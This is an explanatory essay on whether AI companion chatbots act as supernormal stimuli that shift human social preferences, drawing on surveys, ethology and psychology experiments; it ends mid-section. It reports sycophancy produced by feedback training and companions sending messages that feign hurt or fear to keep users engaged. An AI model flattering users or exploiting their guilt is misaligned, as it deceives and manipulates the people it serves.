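# AI companions as supernormal stimuli and the drift of human preferences

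## The argument and the terms it needs

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. Other people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (Axios) reports that the makers of these chatbots did not design them as companions and describe such use as rare. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) count both kinds of chatbot as AI companions because, as psychologists, they care more about the effect on the person than about the product.

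People responded socially to conversational programs long before today's chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA did little more than rephrase what its users typed, yet some of them felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Chatbots can now converse on almost any subject at any hour. Smith and colleagues compare them with the standard definition of a close relationship, in which two partners influence each other strongly, often, across many activities and over a long time. Chatbots do fairly well on frequency and duration. They do worst on mutuality, because a chatbot can change its user's moods and habits, while the user changes only what the chatbot writes next and doesn't have to attend to any needs of the chatbot's.

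A companion that asks for almost nothing has an advantage that no friend can match, and may therefore be a supernormal stimulus. This term, from the study of animal behaviour, means an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved. Mishra (2025), in *Irresistible by Design*, applied it to chatbots and called them perhaps the most sophisticated such stimulus yet, since they amplify the most appealing parts of human company. A further worry is that people who get used to this kind of company may come to want different things from one another. A system designed to give people what they want would then be serving wants that it helped to create.

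### Who uses companions, and how much

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems accounted for 68% of this use, and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. The respondents had signed up for an experiment involving a month of AI conversations, so they may be more interested in talking to AI than UK adults in general.

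American figures are much lower when the question is narrower. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center polled 5,119 people from a panel that represents all US adults. About half used chatbots at all, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Both uses are less common among older adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those 65 and over.

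Three months later, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet. This is higher than Pew's figure mostly because the Center used a broader definition. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of the people it counted, 20% had turned to AI when lonely. They make up about 5% of American adults who use the internet, which is close to Pew's 4%.

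Other high figures need similar qualifications. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults had ever used an AI companion, but nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. Their online panel also overrepresents chatbot users, since 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC. The one-third in Gawel (2026), *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, is a share of generative AI users, a smaller group than all adults.

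Many young people have at least some experience with AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of all respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites one survey of American minors in which 72% had tried an AI companion and another in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Trying a companion is evidently much more common than relying on one.

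Time spent is harder to estimate. The 467 British and American users in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), who all said they already used AI socially, averaged about 5.5 hours a week. The standard deviation was 7.5 hours, which is larger than the average and usually means that many people use a companion a little and a few use it a lot. In Pew's numbers, which are probably the best guide to the general population, a few percent of adults use AI specifically for companionship, with a somewhat higher share among the young. The group with a strong attachment is likely to be smaller still.

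### The five premises

The case for worrying about these people, and about the rest of us if the habit spreads, is a chain of five claims.

1. Some artificial stimuli outdo the natural ones. The standard illustration is the biologist Niko Tinbergen's finding that a bird may prefer an oversized dummy egg to its own.
2. Optimizing for approval produces such stimuli in social life. If developers keep adjusting a system toward the replies that people like best, they end up with a conversation partner more attentive and agreeable than any human can be.
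3. Exposure changes how people judge other people. Friends and partners begin to seem slow, distracted or difficult by comparison.
4. The change alters how they live. They call less often, go out less, or stop looking for a partner.
5. An objective defined by users' preferences then rewards the change. If success means that users get what they prefer, and users have come to prefer the companion, the system scores higher for having moved them.

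The steps in this argument can fail separately, so it is a mistake to accept or reject them all at once, as people often do. AI companions could be supernormal stimuli without affecting human relationships, just as someone can enjoy a very sweet dessert and still enjoy fruit. A man could come to think his wife a poor listener compared with his AI companion and still talk to her as much as before.

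The last premise also depends less on the first than it seems to. It requires only that use shifts preferences toward something the system can easily supply, and convenience alone might cause that shift, even if a companion is no better than a friend at anything. So showing that companions are not supernormal stimuli would remove one explanation of the drift, but the problem of what to optimize would remain if the drift has another cause.

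In a rival account of the middle of the chain, the dissatisfaction comes first. Axios interviewed Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika companion her husband and who had spent years failing to get what she needed from the people in her life. "We're lonely, not stupid," she said of people who choose AI for companionship. Gallup's young companion users reported more loneliness than others, but a survey taken at a single date can rarely show why. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

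### How developers train a chatbot on human feedback

The second premise is about a particular procedure. A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that developers fit to an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well. At that stage it continues text, and it has no settled manner toward whoever is typing. Training on human feedback, which means adjusting the model toward replies that people rate or choose above others, supplies much of that manner. A common version goes like this:

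1. The model produces two or more replies to the same prompt.
2. A person, who may be a paid rater or an ordinary user, picks the one they like better.
3. From a large collection of such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and gives a score. Replies that people would tend to choose get higher scores.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot in many small steps so that high-scoring replies become more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

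This process can make a chatbot act like a friend without anyone deciding that it should. If raters slightly prefer warm replies to curt ones, the reward model learns that preference, and the adjusted chatbot becomes warmer in general, including in conversations no rater saw. Similarly, if people tend to choose replies that take their side, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to affirm a user's views and choices whether or not they merit it. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 35% of users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

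The timing of the judgment also matters. A rater chooses a reply within moments. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect preferences in single interactions like this, then release the model to people who will use it for months. A user who decides after half a year that the habit has done them no good has no obvious way to report it.

Companies can also optimize signals other than approval. Microsoft judged its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session. According to Smith and colleagues, this number rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. High approval doesn't always mean a long session, since a reply that settles a question may please the user and end the conversation. Neither signal measures what happens after the user closes the app.

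### Preferences, and four ways they can drift

A person prefers one thing to another if they rank it higher, meaning they would choose it if offered both with everything else equal. Nobody can observe this ranking directly. Economists usually infer it from what people choose, pollsters from what people say, and AI developers using feedback training from which of two replies someone picks. These methods can give conflicting results, since the same person can pick the flattering reply and sincerely tell a pollster that they dislike flattery.

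A preference is endogenous when the process that is supposed to satisfy it has produced or altered it. Thirst is not endogenous in this sense, because it exists before anyone opens a drinks company, and it is convenient to treat all preferences as fixed in advance in the same way. But suppose someone drinks tea without sugar until a new colleague starts making it sweet. After a month plain tea tastes thin, and the colleague who adds sugar is now giving them what they want. This isn't sinister in itself, since music teachers change their pupils' tastes on purpose, but the fact that the tea drinker got what they wanted is now weaker evidence that the colleague did them a favour. Kirk and colleagues raise the same possibility for AI, that the systems people use now partly determine which systems they will want later.

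Preference drift is a gradual change in what a person wants or chooses through repeated use of a system. The phrase covers at least four things, and people arguing about AI companions often switch from one to another.

The change may be in the standard of comparison, the level against which a person judges an experience as good or poor. For example, a woman whose AI companion answers within seconds starts to find her sister's next-day replies rude, though her sister has always taken a day. One participant in the interviews for *If I Can See You* (2026), partly speculating about how people would react, suggested that after intimacy with an embodied AI companion, real relationships could feel "rather flawed compared to it". In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), another interview study, a participant said that AI outperforms real friends because there is no need to consider its preferences.

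The change may instead be in stated inclination, meaning what people say they would rather do. For example, someone with a free evening might say they'd rather chat with the companion than call a friend, when six months ago they would have said the opposite. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reported that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Surveys can measure inclination easily, but they usually do so only once. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users it surveyed whom they would rather talk to, 59% said friends and family, 11% said AI, and 27% valued both similarly. Without an earlier measurement of the same people, these figures don't show drift in either direction.

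Behaviour is a third thing to distinguish. If a man stops going to his weekly football game and spends the evening on the app instead, that is displacement, which means moving time or effort from human relationships to an AI companion. Some participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described spending more hours with their companion at the expense of friends. Behaviour can also change while preferences stay the same. If the football team folded, the man may be on the app because there is no game to go to.

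The deepest change would be in the values a person endorses on reflection, meaning what they think is worth wanting when they consider it calmly. For example, someone who used to believe that friends should put up with each other's bad moods might think it over and decide that company which takes effort isn't worth having. Clear examples from real life are hard to find. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* had become less concerned with finding romantic fulfilment from a human partner, but she may have either revised her ideal or just lost interest for the time being. People can also keep the old ideal while using AI companions. A respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote that confiding in AI resembles friendship in some ways but leaves out giving to others, which is "a very important element in real relationships".

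Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others. Someone who chats with a companion every night but wishes they didn't has changed their behaviour without changing their values. Someone else can judge their friends more harshly but see them just as often. An experiment in which people rate their partners lower after using a companion therefore bears on the third premise but not the fourth, and a record of fewer evenings out does not by itself show that anyone's standards have changed. The fifth premise depends on which kind of change reaches the training data. A choice between two replies records which one someone leaned toward at that moment, and the record is the same even if, on reflection, they would rather have leaned the other way.

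## What a supernormal stimulus is, and whether a companion is one

The idea that some artificial stimuli provoke stronger responses than natural ones comes from experiments on birds and fish in the middle of the twentieth century. To find out which features of an object an animal responds to, Tinbergen built models that had some features of the real thing and lacked others, and compared how animals responded to them. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he argued that innate behaviour depends on only a few features, which he called sign stimuli. A nesting gull will incubate almost anything rounded. A mother hen ignores a struggling chick under a glass dome, where she can see it but not hear it, yet she runs toward a distress call from behind a screen.

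If a response depends on a few features, someone can build an object that has more of those features than nature supplies.

### Eggs, beaks and red bellies

The clearest examples involve eggs. An oystercatcher, a wading bird, will try to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own while its own lies beside it. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later decorated about two hundred fake eggs and made others that were giant or square. He and his students replaced real eggs with these in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) reviews similar work that found exaggerated responses to particular egg sizes or colours in herring gulls, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

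Tinbergen's most famous subjects were herring gull chicks. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck showed chicks a series of slightly different model heads to see how the changes affected their behaviour. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, even though it looked nothing like a head.

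In spring the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, turns red underneath and defends a territory against other males. Tinbergen placed models in more than 20 occupied territories, in irregular order and for a fixed time. Some were red underneath and others were silvery like a female. The owners attacked the red ones much more intensely, even when the model was barely fish-shaped. When he replaced an owner with a model, a red one appreciably slowed the neighbours' invasion, while a silver one had hardly any effect. A male raised alone responded to red in the same way before it had ever seen another stickleback.

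The result as described shows that one crude cue can trigger much of a response in these fish. It doesn't show supernormal stimulation, though people often cite it as a case, because a dummy could trigger much of the response and still provoke less fighting than a live rival. Tinbergen advised comparing the best model with the live animal before drawing conclusions.

Two of the best-known examples come from outside the laboratory. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and in a reed warbler's nest a single cuckoo chick makes begging calls that sound like a whole brood of warblers. The foster parents forage more to match. In Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that males of the beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown with small glass bumps, rather like a much larger version of the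 female's wing covers. Natural selection shaped the cuckoo's call because cuckoos gain from it, but an object can also become a supernormal stimulus by accident, since nobody gained from the beetles' mistake and the bottle's makers presumably never thought about beetles.

### What later experiments changed

The textbook gull story is neater than the data. Carel ten Cate, a behavioural biologist at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had once worked, obtained the original data sheets for the bill-spot experiment. His former doctoral student Machteld (2013) recounts the findings on her blog. The chicks had pecked more at a bill with a black spot than at one with the natural red spot. Tinbergen later blamed this on having shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to compensate. Over the years his accounts moved further from the data, until he was describing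 an experiment he had never carried out, in which he showed all the models equally often.

Ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of the old models. When they showed the red spot more often than the others, the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately, and it again failed to rank first. When they showed every model equally often, red ranked first. Tinbergen was right that chicks prefer red, although his own experiment hadn't shown it. The replication also found that repetition reduces chicks' interest even in their favourite stimulus.

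All of this concerns the spot. The banded rod is a separate finding, and Tinbergen and Perdeck reported no statistical test for it. Ross-Smith tested it on lesser black-backed gulls, a closely related species, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. In an experiment with 31 chicks from an incubator, the rod drew 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds and a realistic cardboard head drew 17.1. The gap was much larger in a second experiment with 22 other chicks, at 20.9 to 10.4. In a third, with another 22, the gap was 22.0 to 20.1, which was not statistically significant. The other models in that last experiment each had three of the rod's four special features, and the chicks pecked at a high rate throughout. The effect seems to be real, but its size varied between experiments.

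Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features separately. Adding white stripes to the ordinary head raised the pecking rate by 6.7 pecks, and making the bill red raised it by 3.5. Lengthening or thinning the bill did almost nothing. Together these gains come to about 11 pecks, very close to the 10.5-peck difference between the whole rod and the head in the same experiment. Tinbergen called this kind of addition heterogeneous summation, meaning that different cues contribute to one total, so more of one can make up for less of another. He had seen it in grayling butterflies, whose males chase passing females. A white model that glided attracted few males, and painting it dark improved it as much as making it flutter.

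Large white-headed gulls have no white stripes on their bills, so the rod's stripes, its most powerful feature, do not exaggerate anything about the parent. Ross-Smith found some support for another explanation, that the rod resembles food, since young chicks eat reddish, segmented worms. In an earlier American study, chicks made peeping calls at model heads but were relatively quiet while they pecked at rods, which suggests that they weren't treating the rod as a parent. An observer who counted only pecks would have missed this difference. Similarly, a person's strong response to an AI companion does not by itself show what they are responding to.

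The stickleback finding has held up less well than the gull finding. Herz, Peeke and Wyers (1969), in *Waning of the aggressive response to male models in the three-spined stickleback*, showed territorial males wooden models for two minutes a day over 12 days. The amount of red made no significant difference to the number of attacks, and biting started high but dropped markedly. *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression* reports that males tended to bite a dummy without red more than one with it. The suggested explanation is that red both provokes and intimidates rivals. If so, more red could lead to less fighting.

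### Why an extreme can beat the real thing

One explanation is that natural selection can only correct mistakes that animals have the opportunity to make. Chicks from larger gull eggs tend to hatch in better condition, so a gull that favoured the larger of two eggs would do well, while one that favoured undersized eggs or pebbles would leave fewer descendants. But no wild gull ever met an egg the size of a football, so none lost a brood by preferring one. A rough rule such as "the bigger the better" could therefore survive without an upper limit, and the preference for giant eggs would stay hidden until somebody made one. *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) gave an early version of this argument.

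The other explanation, peak shift, comes from experiments on learning. After an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one doesn't, it responds most strongly to a stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

Simple arithmetic can produce this. Suppose a pigeon gets grain for pecking a disc of size 5 and nothing for pecking a disc of size 3. The reward builds up a tendency to peck that is strongest at 5 and spreads to similar sizes. Let it be a bell curve of height 1 and standard deviation 2. The lack of reward builds up a tendency to hold back, centred on 3, with height 0.6 and the same spread. The net response to a disc of size x is the difference between them:

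R(x) = e^(−(x−5)²/8) − 0.6 × e^(−(x−3)²/8)

| Disc size | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The net response peaks near 5.7, a size that never brought the pigeon any grain. The peak shifts because the curve for pecking is flat at its top, so pecking barely drops just above 5, while the curve for holding back is still falling steeply. The shift depends on the two discs being similar. With the unrewarded disc at 0 instead of 3, the peak would move only to about 5.1.

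The preference also has a limit. Above a size of about 6.4, the pigeon responds less than it does to the rewarded disc. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) therefore describes peak shift as a directional but limited preference for unusual stimuli. Ross-Smith's chicks also pecked most at rods of intermediate thickness, 3 to 4.5 mm, and less at rods of 1 mm or 12 mm.

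The distinction between supernormal preferences, usually considered innate, and peak shift, considered learned, may not be fundamental. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed how animals from insects to mammals respond to novel stimuli, and found no difference in principle between the two biases. If so, the case that companions are supernormal stimuli doesn't require evidence that people evolved a fixed response to chat. Someone who has learned that attentive listeners are rewarding and slightly distracted ones aren't might respond most to a listener more attentive than any they have met. This is only an extrapolation from pigeons, but it would explain where the preference comes from.

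### Barrett's extension to people

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard, applied the idea to modern human life. In her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), she argues that animals mostly meet supernormal stimuli when an experimenter builds them, whereas humans build their own. Her examples run "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable for most of human history, so a taste for them was useful, and sweets now supply them in concentrations that no fruit can match. Her example closest to AI companions is television, which she has described as exaggerating social cues such as laughter and smiling faces. In *Supernormal stimuli*, published in The Scientist, she compared people to female chickadees that preferred undersized males wearing little pointed caps, because the healthiest males naturally have the highest crests.

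The examples are not equally good. Candy fits well, since the cue (sweetness), the thing it used to indicate (ripe fruit) and the exaggeration are all easy to identify. The cue that an atomic bomb exaggerates is much harder to identify, because a bomb extends what an aggressive person can do, which is different from drawing a stronger response from the person. Entertainment falls in between, because a comedy contains more laughter than an ordinary evening but may also just be funnier.

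A common objection to comparing people with gull chicks is that people learn from experience, think about what they are doing, and tire of things. Tinbergen would have accepted part of this, since he limited his claims about sign stimuli to innate behaviour and thought that learning made animals more selective. He cited work by the zoologist Alfred Seitz on a small African fish. Males reared in isolation would court something as simple as a silvery ball, but males reared among their own kind courted no model, however accurate. Adult humans have spent decades among their own kind, so they may be similarly selective. And if sticklebacks attack a wooden rival less and less over 12 days, a person might well lose interest in a chatbot that praises everything.

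But learning doesn't always weaken the response to exaggerated stimuli. In peak shift, learning produces the preference for a value beyond any that was rewarded. Seitz's fish kept fighting very simple dummies whether or not they had grown up with other fish, so experience had refined another of their responses but not this one. As for tiring, the sticklebacks saw the same piece of wood every day, whereas an AI companion writes a new reply each time.

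The strongest part of the objection is that people can reflect, and Barrett makes reflection part of her remedy. She wants people to recognise supernormal stimuli and to rely on intellect and self-control. Knowing that a manufacturer engineered a biscuit can stop someone from buying it, but the biscuit still tastes just as sweet, so the pull may remain even in a person who usually resists it. Barrett's thesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about what attracts people than as a prediction of what they will do.

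### Supernormal, or simply better

People prefer central heating to a camp fire, and nobody needs a theory of animal behaviour to explain why. If "supernormal" meant only "artificial and more popular", it would apply to most successful inventions. Four conditions can separate the interesting cases from the rest:

1. People respond to some cue that ordinarily goes with something valuable to them.
2. The artificial thing presents that cue more strongly than natural things do.
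3. It draws a stronger response than the natural thing when the two compete for people in a similar state of need.
4. The stronger response doesn't bring a matching gain in the valuable thing.

Central heating meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because a cold person wants warmth and gets it. The oystercatcher's giant egg meets all four, including the fourth, because no chick will hatch from it. Tinbergen didn't need the fourth condition, because an experimenter's dummy is obviously worthless to the animal. It is needed for products that people choose and pay for, which can meet it to different degrees. Fruit juice, for example, is sweeter than an apple and still contains some of what makes apples worth eating.

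The condition about need is there because a very motivated animal will respond to almost anything. Tinbergen mentioned a captive robin that mated with a dead companion, but warned that such behaviour is common in isolated animals and doesn't prove that they can't tell good models from bad ones. A starving man's enthusiasm for stale bread doesn't show that the bread is a supernormal stimulus. A lonely user's devotion to an AI companion may likewise come from the strength of the companion's cues, from loneliness, or from both.

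### The companion, cue by cue

A companion presents many cues together, and some are much stronger than in human company while others are missing.

| Cue | What it usually goes with in a friend | In an AI companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Willingness to put other things aside for you | Much stronger: replies within seconds at any hour |
| Attention | Your importance to someone with limited attention | Much stronger: no distractions or competing concerns |
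| Agreement | The honest judgment of someone who might have disagreed | Stronger, particularly where training has produced sycophancy |
| Praise | Having done something well | Stronger and more frequent |
| Memory | Lasting interest in your life | Stronger where the system stores details, though systems vary |
| Touch | Closeness, comfort and safety | Absent in text and voice |
| Cost | Commitment, because time and effort are scarce | Almost absent |
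| Shared history | Events that both of you lived through | Weak: past conversations only |
| Need | The chance to matter to someone | Simulated at most, as far as anyone knows |

Agreement and praise come closest to the giant egg. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether she was right to walk out of a family dinner. If the friend says yes, the answer is informative because the friend could have said no, and has at other times. A sycophantic chatbot would have said yes in any case, so its answer is not evidence that she was right, though it may be just as pleasant to hear, or more so. This meets the fourth condition, because she gets the pleasure of agreement without the information that made it useful.

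Availability and attention are harder to classify. When a friend gets out of bed at three in the morning to talk, the conversation helps and getting up shows commitment. A companion supplies only the conversation. But that may be most of what someone wants when they can't sleep and want to put a worry into words, and then the companion is better than a friend who is asleep. Memory is similar. A companion that remembers a user's medical condition is useful because the user doesn't have to explain it again every week. But when a friend remembers the date of your operation, it also shows that they were thinking about you, and a stored line of text doesn't show that. A user who takes the companion's reminder as a sign of affection is responding to an exaggerated cue.

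A companion gives up nothing by being available, so it can be available without limit. This also explains much of the rest of the table. Friends have to give up something else to offer their attention, which makes it informative but also leads them to ration it. Developers therefore can't make a companion more like a friend in this respect without removing the constant availability that attracts people.

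Whether a companion is a supernormal stimulus depends on the combined effect of its cues. If social cues sum as they do for gull chicks, a large surplus of attention could make up for a lack of touch. For most people it evidently doesn't, at least not yet. Most of the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey would rather talk to friends and family, so for them the companion as a whole fails the third condition. This evidence is rough, because stated preference is not the same as response, but it would be strange to call a stimulus supernormal if most people said they preferred the natural one.

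Cues can also conflict instead of adding. Tinbergen gave herring gulls a wooden egg of normal shape painted bright red, a colour they throw out of the nest. The gulls repeatedly started to sit on it because of its shape, then stopped to peck at it because of its colour. Some users may feel a similar conflict when a warm reply is a little too perfect and reminds them that nobody is there. There is also evidence that people prefer moderate warmth in a chatbot to extreme warmth, as we would expect from peak shift, where the preference for exaggeration is limited.

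The term "supernormal stimulus" fits some parts of a companion better than it fits the whole. Agreement and praise probably qualify. Availability, attention and memory qualify for some purposes but are ordinary improvements for others. A text companion as a whole does not seem to be a supernormal friend for most people, although it may be for a minority. This could change with the technology, since summation implies that adding a convincing voice, a face or a body would strengthen the response even if the words stayed the same.

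### A rival account from attachment and care

Julian De Freitas, who studies companion apps at Harvard Business School, instead explains their appeal by describing companions as unusually strong targets of attachment and caregiving. Attachment is the bond that leads a child to seek out a particular parent when frightened, and an adult to turn to a particular partner. Caregiving is the tendency to look after whatever seems to depend on us. In this account, a companion appeals to its user by becoming a particular individual they feel attached to or want to look after, and it may not need to outdo humans on any single cue.

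The two accounts differ on whether one companion can replace another. A gull chick pecks at any rod with the right stripes, and if the supernormal account fully explains a companion's appeal, a user should be equally happy with any companion that supplies as much attention and praise. Attached people instead want the one they know, and they grieve when it is gone. After Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023, De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt that their companion's identity had changed mourned the old one and valued the new one less. That looks much more like attachment than a response to a supernormal stimulus, although these users had also lost a feature they enjoyed, which presumably explains some of their anger.

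Caregiving complicates the last row of the table, because users often act as though a chatbot has needs, even if it has none. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) describes Replika users who feel compelled to attend to their companion's imagined or stated needs, and who feel guilt and shame at "abandoning" it by deleting or neglecting an account. Some companions add to this by sending messages in which they appear hurt or afraid. One user wrote on Reddit that he worried about what would happen to his Replika if he could no longer talk to it, and for about a day he couldn't bring himself to open a conversation. He said he knew it was a program. His reluctance is hard to explain if all he wanted was attention and praise, because he was going without both for the companion's sake.

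Knox and colleagues also recall the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which distressed many children. It was a weak companion by the standards of the table. It had a crude display and a beep, offered almost no praise and remembered nothing. But it needed feeding, and that seems to have been enough for children to bond with it. This favours De Freitas's account, at least for care, because a strong bond formed without strong cues of the kind that friends provide.

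A defender of the supernormal account could reply that need is also a cue, and that software can exaggerate it. A cuckoo chick exploits its foster parents' tendency to respond to this cue. A human friend's crisis eventually ends, but a companion can present itself as lonely every evening for years, and Knox and colleagues note that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint. On this reading, the caregiving half of De Freitas's account describes another supernormal stimulus, and the disagreement is mostly about attachment to a particular individual, which has no parallel in the gull experiments.

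The two could also operate at different times. Exaggerated attention and agreement might explain why someone returns in the first week, and attachment why they stay after the novelty wears off. The cleanest way to separate them would be to offer long-standing users a new companion in which every cue is stronger but there is no shared past. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. If users switch readily, the strength of the cues probably kept them with the old companion. If they refuse, reducing flattery might make companions more honest without making established users much less attached.

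## Idealized images and the standard people judge by

Using a text companion could make people's friends seem worse, even if the companion isn't a supernormal friend for most people. Psychologists have studied a similar possibility since at least 1980 by showing people pictures of unusually attractive strangers and then asking them to rate somebody ordinary.

A contrast effect occurs when exposure to a more extreme example lowers a person's judgment of something of the same kind. After a weekend in a friend's enormous house, your own flat seems cramped. You would still give its size correctly, but your standard of comparison has risen.

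Three other processes can look like a contrast effect. Perceptual adaptation changes what looks normal, so an ordinary face looks squashed after a few minutes of viewing stretched ones. This happens with any unusual face, beautiful or not. In social comparison with oneself, viewers judge themselves less favorably after seeing other people. A woman who scrolls past athletes may think less of her own body but no less of her husband's. In a lasting change of taste, someone comes to want something different and still wants it long after the exposure has ended. Researchers can't distinguish a lasting change from a passing one with a questionnaire given five minutes after a slideshow.

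### Centrefolds and partners

The psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres reported in 1980 that brief exposure to very attractive people, such as media figures, lowered ratings of acquaintances of the opposite sex. In 1989, they and Laurie Goldberg extended the work to romantic partners. The researchers randomly assigned people in heterosexual relationships to look at 16 opposite-sex centrefolds from adult magazines or 16 pieces of abstract art, then asked them how attracted they were to their partners and how much they loved them (Lehmiller, 2016, *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men’s Relationships*). Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less of both, while women showed no such effect.

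People cited this result for decades as evidence that pornography damages relationships, but the study included only 30 men. (IFLScience reports 63, which probably includes the women.) With about 15 men in each group, a difference has to be roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation to reach statistical significance. A study this small can therefore detect only large effects, and it tends to exaggerate the ones it detects.

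Rhonda Balzarini and three colleagues repeated the experiment three times, with advice from Kenrick and at least 120 men in each study. They expected to confirm the original finding. Men who saw centrefolds did not report less attraction or love than men who saw abstract art in any of the three studies, and there was still no effect when the new results were combined with the old ones. With about 60 men per group, each study would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely, at least under these conditions. Balzarini said in *Exposure to pornography doesn’t reduce attraction and love for romantic partners* (Dolan, 2017) that the effect may be very small or may not exist.

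The replications took place online instead of in a laboratory like the original, and they came 27 years later, when nude pictures were much easier to find. Lehmiller argues that an effect confined to laboratories would matter little in practice, since most people now watch pornography online. Balzarini suggested that people now see nude pictures so often that a centrefold may no longer produce a contrast effect.

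A newer experiment, described in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025), found a contrast effect again. The psychologist Alicia McLean assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, a pirate action film or a pirate cartoon. Heterosexual men who watched the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than other heterosexual men did. Women and people of other orientations showed no such effect. About two-thirds of the participants were women, so probably no more than 16 heterosexual men watched each film. Half an hour of film is a stronger exposure than 16 photographs and might have an effect that photographs don't, but this result comes from one small subgroup in a study with many outcome measures, so it deserves less weight than three larger studies that agree.

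Arousal may also affect men's judgments without raising their standards. In an experiment whose abstract appears in National Affairs, the attractiveness of familiar women stood out less to heterosexual men, relative to that of new women, after pornographic slideshows than after slideshows of clothed women. Homosexual men did not show this effect. This looks more like an increased interest in novelty than a contrast effect.

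### Adaptation to altered faces

The evidence for perceptual adaptation is much firmer. For example, Alais, Stephens and Taubert (2025) measured attractiveness directly in *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness*. They edited photographs of faces to give each one seven lip sizes, from three steps thinner than natural to three steps fuller. Thirty-two students rated the faces, then looked for 15 seconds at a face with lips two steps fuller or thinner than natural, with four-second reminders before later ratings.

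When the students rated the same face again, the lip size they found most attractive had moved about 0.4 of a step toward the one they had been looking at, or roughly a fifth of the way. This happened with both thin and full lips, so the shift doesn't depend on the altered face being an ideal. The shift was smaller when the students rated a face other than the one they had adapted to, at 0.15 of a step for full lips and 0.29 for thin ones.

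Adaptation to filter-style editing may be less specific to faces. Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, showed people heavily blurred, heavily sharpened or unaltered photographs of celebrities, then asked them to pick the original from a pair containing one slightly altered picture. The first experiment had 48 participants. People in every group tended to pick slightly sharpened faces over the real ones, but those who had seen blurred faces did so less. The blurred and sharpened groups differed by 1.1 standard deviations. Blurred faces shown upside down also had an effect, which suggests that people had adjusted to blur in general rather than formed a new idea of what a face should look like.

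Buerling and colleagues still found a difference five minutes after adaptation, though a separate experiment with a three-second delay gave only a marginal result. *Face Adaptation Effects* (Strobach and Carbon, 2013), a review of earlier work, reports that longer viewing produces stronger effects. It also reports that changes to the distance between a famous person's eyes and mouth could affect judgments a week later, which is long for an aftereffect but far from a permanent change in taste. At that time, nobody had measured how long shifts in attractiveness last.

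### Filters, Instagram and the viewer's own body

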